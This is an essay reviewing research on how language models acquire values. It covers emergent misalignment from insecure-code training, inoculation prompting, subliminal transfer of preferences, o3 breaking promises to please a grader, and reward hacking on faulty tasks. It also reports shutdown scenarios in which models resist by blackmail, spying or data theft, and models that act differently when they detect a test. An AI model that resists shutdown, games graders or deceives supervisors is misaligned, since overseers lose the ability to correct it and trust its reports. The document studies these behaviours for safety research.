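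advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / spread of rewards in the group

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely. The numerator works much like a reward prediction error, since it compares the reward with what the model usually gets.

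Reward would be far too slow a way to teach a language. Heylighen (2026) points out in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that people would have to approve or reject too many answers. A language model therefore learns from text first, and by the time reward training starts, it already has concepts that describe most of what it does. A mouse learning to turn left at a sound has no comparable description of its own behaviour.

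### Insecure code, with and without a reason

In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then started giving harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model suggested a bored user try random expired medicines, gave tips for making money that involved theft and violence, and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment.

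They also trained a model on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, and this model didn't become broadly harmful. If a model learned only from the act of writing insecure code, the two sets of examples should have had much the same effect. The request changed what the model learned, because writing a flaw for a security class helps the person who asked, whereas slipping one into a customer's program betrays the customer. The model could use the request because it had already learned from text what such requests mean.

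This is hard to reconcile with the view that repeating an act is enough to instil a value. It is easier to reconcile with Pope and Turner's shard theory, in which training strengthens whatever led to the act. An actor who lies on stage every night is practising the thoughts of someone following a script, so we wouldn't expect her to start lying to her friends.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used the effect of description as a training technique. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model applied both habits to other questions. They then trained GPT-4.1 on the same answers, but put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each one. When they tested the model without the instruction, it answered in English but still often used capitals.

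In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained on them without any added instruction later used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the Spanish training examples included the instruction, the model reliably used French.

The same method worked against emergent misalignment. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example of insecure code greatly reduced the model's harmful answers afterwards, although it still learned to write insecure code. Telling the model that its code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention the error did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad example less surprising, so training on it changes the model's general behaviour less. If they are right, the request for teaching material in Betley's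 study also worked as an inoculation.

One of their experiments tests whether the effect of such a prompt depends on what the model has already learned. They taught a smaller model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. After this training, "You are Bob" worked about as well as the direct instruction to speak Spanish, which it hadn't done before. "You are Alice" worked less well, and nobody has explained why.

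Inoculation has other weaknesses. Some prompts can bring the suppressed behaviour back, including a short one about the security of the model's code. Inoculated models also give harmful answers very occasionally, and suppressing Spanish in GPT-4.1 partly interfered with learning to write in capitals. Tan and colleagues tested only training on examples, though they cite another study in which a similar method helped with reward training.

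### How far one lesson spreads

One of Tan and colleagues' datasets contained only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it produced some emergent misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. This result makes it harder to believe that the model trained on insecure code behaved badly because it had learned from the code that it was a bad character. The prompt about an evil assistant reduced the effect of the unpopular tastes as well, and Tan and colleagues infer that the model trained on them somehow detected malice in the answers. Perhaps odd examples of any kind move a model away from its usual helpful character, and some of the other characters in its training text are nasty.

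Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that narrow training affects answers to some questions much more than others. They could partly predict which questions would be most affected by looking at the network's activity on them before the narrow training began. So the result depends on what the model was already like, as well as on the training.

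In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much narrower result from reward training in *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. They trained a version of Claude on the worst reward tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible, so that cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat readily. But on tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It helped with the plot only when the researchers added a prompt saying that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

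A possible reason for the difference is that the cheating tasks all had a grader, which distinguished the situations where cheating could raise the score, while the insecure code had no similar cue. If this is the reason, the cheating is more like one of Pope and Turner's shards, which are active in settings similar to those where reward formed them, than like a motivational value that holds across many situations.

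Training a model to behave well in one area can also improve its behaviour in others. OpenAI researchers added to their usual reward training a small amount that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for people's well-being. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 independent tests. Training on health conversations alone reduced deception and cheating in other areas, and training without any health or science conversations still improved health scores. This suggests that the model did more than memorise good answers about medicine, since it also became more honest about code.

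### Examples with reasons and without them

Chloe Li and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program compared training on examples alone with training on examples and stated reasons. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment in which they first trained two identical models on different documents. One model's documents explained certain tastes in cheese by pro-American values, and the other's explained them by affordability. They then trained both models on the same statements of those tastes, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux. Afterwards, the first model took more pro-American positions on policy, and the second came to favour accessible products in art and fashion.

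Both models learned the same tastes from the same examples, so the examples can't explain the difference. The documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, not just mention both.

The group then tested more serious scenarios, in which an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down and could resist by blackmail, spying or stealing data. The figures are average rates of harmful behaviour.

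| Model | Before | With another method, from OpenAI | With stated reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |

Documents that explained the values behind the rules also worked better than the rules alone. Models given only the rules sometimes reinterpreted them to excuse harm, for instance by treating their own deletion as one of the irreversible acts the rules were meant to prevent.

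These results are some of the best evidence that words shape values. But the reasons didn't replace training on behaviour, because every model in the cheese experiment also trained on examples. Li's group studied only one kind of harmful conduct and didn't test whether the effect survives heavy reward training, where it seems most likely to fail.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Models can pass some preferences to each other without describing them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model with a favourite animal can pass on that preference through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to preferences for actors and politicians.

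The researchers first told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal or person, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. After filtering the results, they trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of them. They trained a control copy on numbers from a model given no such instruction. When the favourite was Donald Trump, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The numbers showed no obvious sign of the preference. In the case of pandas, a statistical test did barely better than guessing at distinguishing the teacher's sequences from ordinary ones.

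A language model may acquire a preference even from text that contradicts that preference. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model that favoured dolphins paraphrased ordinary writing, and a student model was trained on the paraphrases. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the writing was about something else, and by 18.1 when it contradicted the preference. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a student can also acquire a judge's traits from the judge's scores alone.

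But the effect is unreliable. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in a third model, Ministral 8B. Training on chess moves transmitted preferences less well than training on numbers. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured them. Subliminal learning works most consistently when teacher and student start as the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), though a broad enough range of questions can transmit a trait between different models.

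That condition suggests that when two networks start out identical, a change that makes one imitate the other's numbers may also move it towards the other's preferences. This is probably the closest anyone has come to passing on a preference through behaviour alone, since nothing in the sequences refers to pandas. But the student had already learned about pandas from text, and children don't start life with a copy of a parent's brain. So the experiment is more useful for qualifying the results on insecure code than for explaining how people acquire values. Although a description can change what a model learns from an example, the model may also learn things that don't depend on any description.

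### What a model learns from its grader

When a manager rewards honesty, an employee may come to value honesty or may learn to give the manager what he wants. The employee's behaviour looks the same either way while the manager still wants honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart in language models.

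The researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reward training, which was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leadership wanted the task finished. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

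The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor. They ran about 300 trials for each result.

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

Changing the grader's supposed wishes therefore changed the rate of promise-breaking by 16 percentage points in the early version and 78 in the late one. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents. Training on documents in which the leadership wanted honesty barely changed that rate, but training on documents in which the grader wanted honesty greatly reduced it. The early version became more honest with either set of documents, probably because both discussed honesty so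 much.

The method is like telling the man who buys ecological washing powder that its maker pollutes a river, to see whether he still buys it. Højmark and colleagues also tested it on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, it identified the right party each time. In another model, training that rewarded cheating raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

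The o3 result may not hold for all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) reports trying the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward training, and not finding the effect. The two models had different reward training, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that any amount of reward makes a model seek it.

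Reward can also spread traits that no grader is looking for. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small artificial learner. A trait that merely went along with good answers became more common during training, and one that went along with bad answers became rarer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rule for how fast this happens:

growth of a behaviour = learning constant × share of answers showing it × its average advantage

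Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers sound very confident, and 12 of those are right. Of the other 80, 40 are right. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, the average reward is 0.52 and the standard deviation is about 0.5, so confident answers have an average advantage of (0.6 − 0.52) / 0.5 = 0.16. Their share grows by 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032 times the learning constant. The model will sound increasingly confident, although the grader checked only whether its answers were right.

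Reward can't strengthen a behaviour that never appears in a model's answers. Text and examples are therefore important even in reward training, because they supply the behaviours that reward selects from. The Beam report found that how a model behaves after imitation training helps predict how it behaves after reward training, though reward can greatly change how common a behaviour is.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research propose a general framework for measuring these pressures. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a toy model, that training a language model with reward on more varied tasks makes it more likely to seek reward. A trick for sorting lists earns reward only on sorting tasks, but working out what the grader rewards and doing it can earn reward on every task.

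Rigoli used nearly the same reasoning to explain why people adopt rules such as "do not lie", which bring good results in almost every situation. For a model that is graded on every task, the rule that brings good results almost everywhere may be "please the grader".

### What models say and what they choose

The values that language models state also often do not match the actions they choose. Hua Shen and colleagues (2025) asked models how much they agreed with values from Schwartz's survey, for particular countries and topics, then had them choose between actions that expressed or went against each value. The mismatch varied by model and situation. Choosing a described action is only a verbal report about conduct, so the mismatch could be different for an agent that can actually delete files or send emails.

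Another problem with such tests is that a model may detect them. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's wishes openly, one model's answer looked loyal to users, but its reasoning said it should side with them because graders would reward that. This is partly why they trained the information into the models instead.

Written reasoning can't be relied on either. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned one. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also left out the real influence on their choice, but the researchers couldn't inspect their thinking directly.

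Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reason about how an evaluator will judge them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for choosing between models, though not for estimating how often a model would misbehave.

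Language models are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher can give a model the same choice 300 times and change a single thing it has learned.

### Millidge and Byrnes on machines

Beren Millidge expected a model trained on human text to form much the same value concepts as people do, and thought this would be the easiest part of teaching it values. The evidence strongly supports him, because a model couldn't respond so differently to code for a customer and code for a class, or to two explanations of a taste for cream cheese, without fairly rich concepts of what people are doing and why.

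He was less sure that reward would make a model pursue the concepts its developers had in mind. OpenAI's work on beneficial traits suggests that it can. The o3 experiment suggests that reward can just as well make a model pursue a different concept, such as what a grader wants. Millidge hoped that AI could learn to behave as people say they should rather than as they do, but people have also written a lot about cheats and flatterers, so the text supplies those concepts too.

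Steven Byrnes thinks that what he calls Approval Reward makes people proud of keeping norms. His firmest prediction is that agents that learn mainly from reward will have no equivalent unless programmers write one into their reward function. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he adds that nobody yet knows how to do that. Language models, by contrast, show some of the behaviour he associates with Approval Reward because they imitate people who have it. Byrnes takes no side on whether this will last as models become more powerful.

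The late version of o3 behaved somewhat like the robot in Byrnes's example, which learns to want someone to notice it following rules. That is only indirect support for his view, because o3 had learned from human text before its reward training. The Claude model that Qi's group trained to cheat is evidence against his view, since it still refused to help with terrorism when there was no sign of a grader. The scruples it had learned by imitation survived a good deal of reward for cheating. To test Byrnes's main claim, someone would have to train an agent by reward alone, with no human text, in a world where others punish cheats. If the agent kept playing fair after learning that nobody could detect or punish cheating, that would be evidence against his claim.

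### Preferences without a body

Francis Heylighen, of the Free University of Brussels, doubts that a language model could have values of its own, however well it behaved. He defines values as systematic preferences and traces them to the need of living things to stay alive. A cell must let food in and keep poison out, or it dies. Evolution then gave animals internal ways to detect mistakes before they become fatal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. In people, these mechanisms extend to feelings, beliefs and social norms.

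Heylighen argues that language models have "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values", because they don't maintain themselves. If a data centre lost power, the model would stop without doing anything to restore the supply. In his view, models absorb human values from text and can apply them, but lack the bodily needs that make values persist when no user is asking for anything. He also argues that we needn't fear models seeking power, because developers select them for being useful, and that flattery is the more likely danger.

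The distinction captures something true about where preferences come from, but it is less useful for predicting conduct. In the shutdown scenarios, before Li's group trained them, two models with no metabolism acted harmfully to preserve themselves in more than half of cases on average. Heylighen could reply that they were imitating people, who do want to survive. He may be right, but blackmailing an engineer is harmful even if the model is only imitating people. Heylighen describes reinforcement learning as a faster form of the trial and error behind evolution, and the o3 results suggest that this kind of selection can favour satisfying the grader over serving the developer.

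Much of what people value is also "acquired". The woman may have learned honesty from her parents' explanations, and nobody would call it less her own. If a motivational value is a lasting disposition, a model could in principle have one, whether or not it feels anything when it acts. Heylighen's strongest point is then about persistence, which researchers can measure. The OpenAI model trained on beneficial traits resisted prompts that badly destabilised the ordinary model, and harmful training eroded its good behaviour more slowly.
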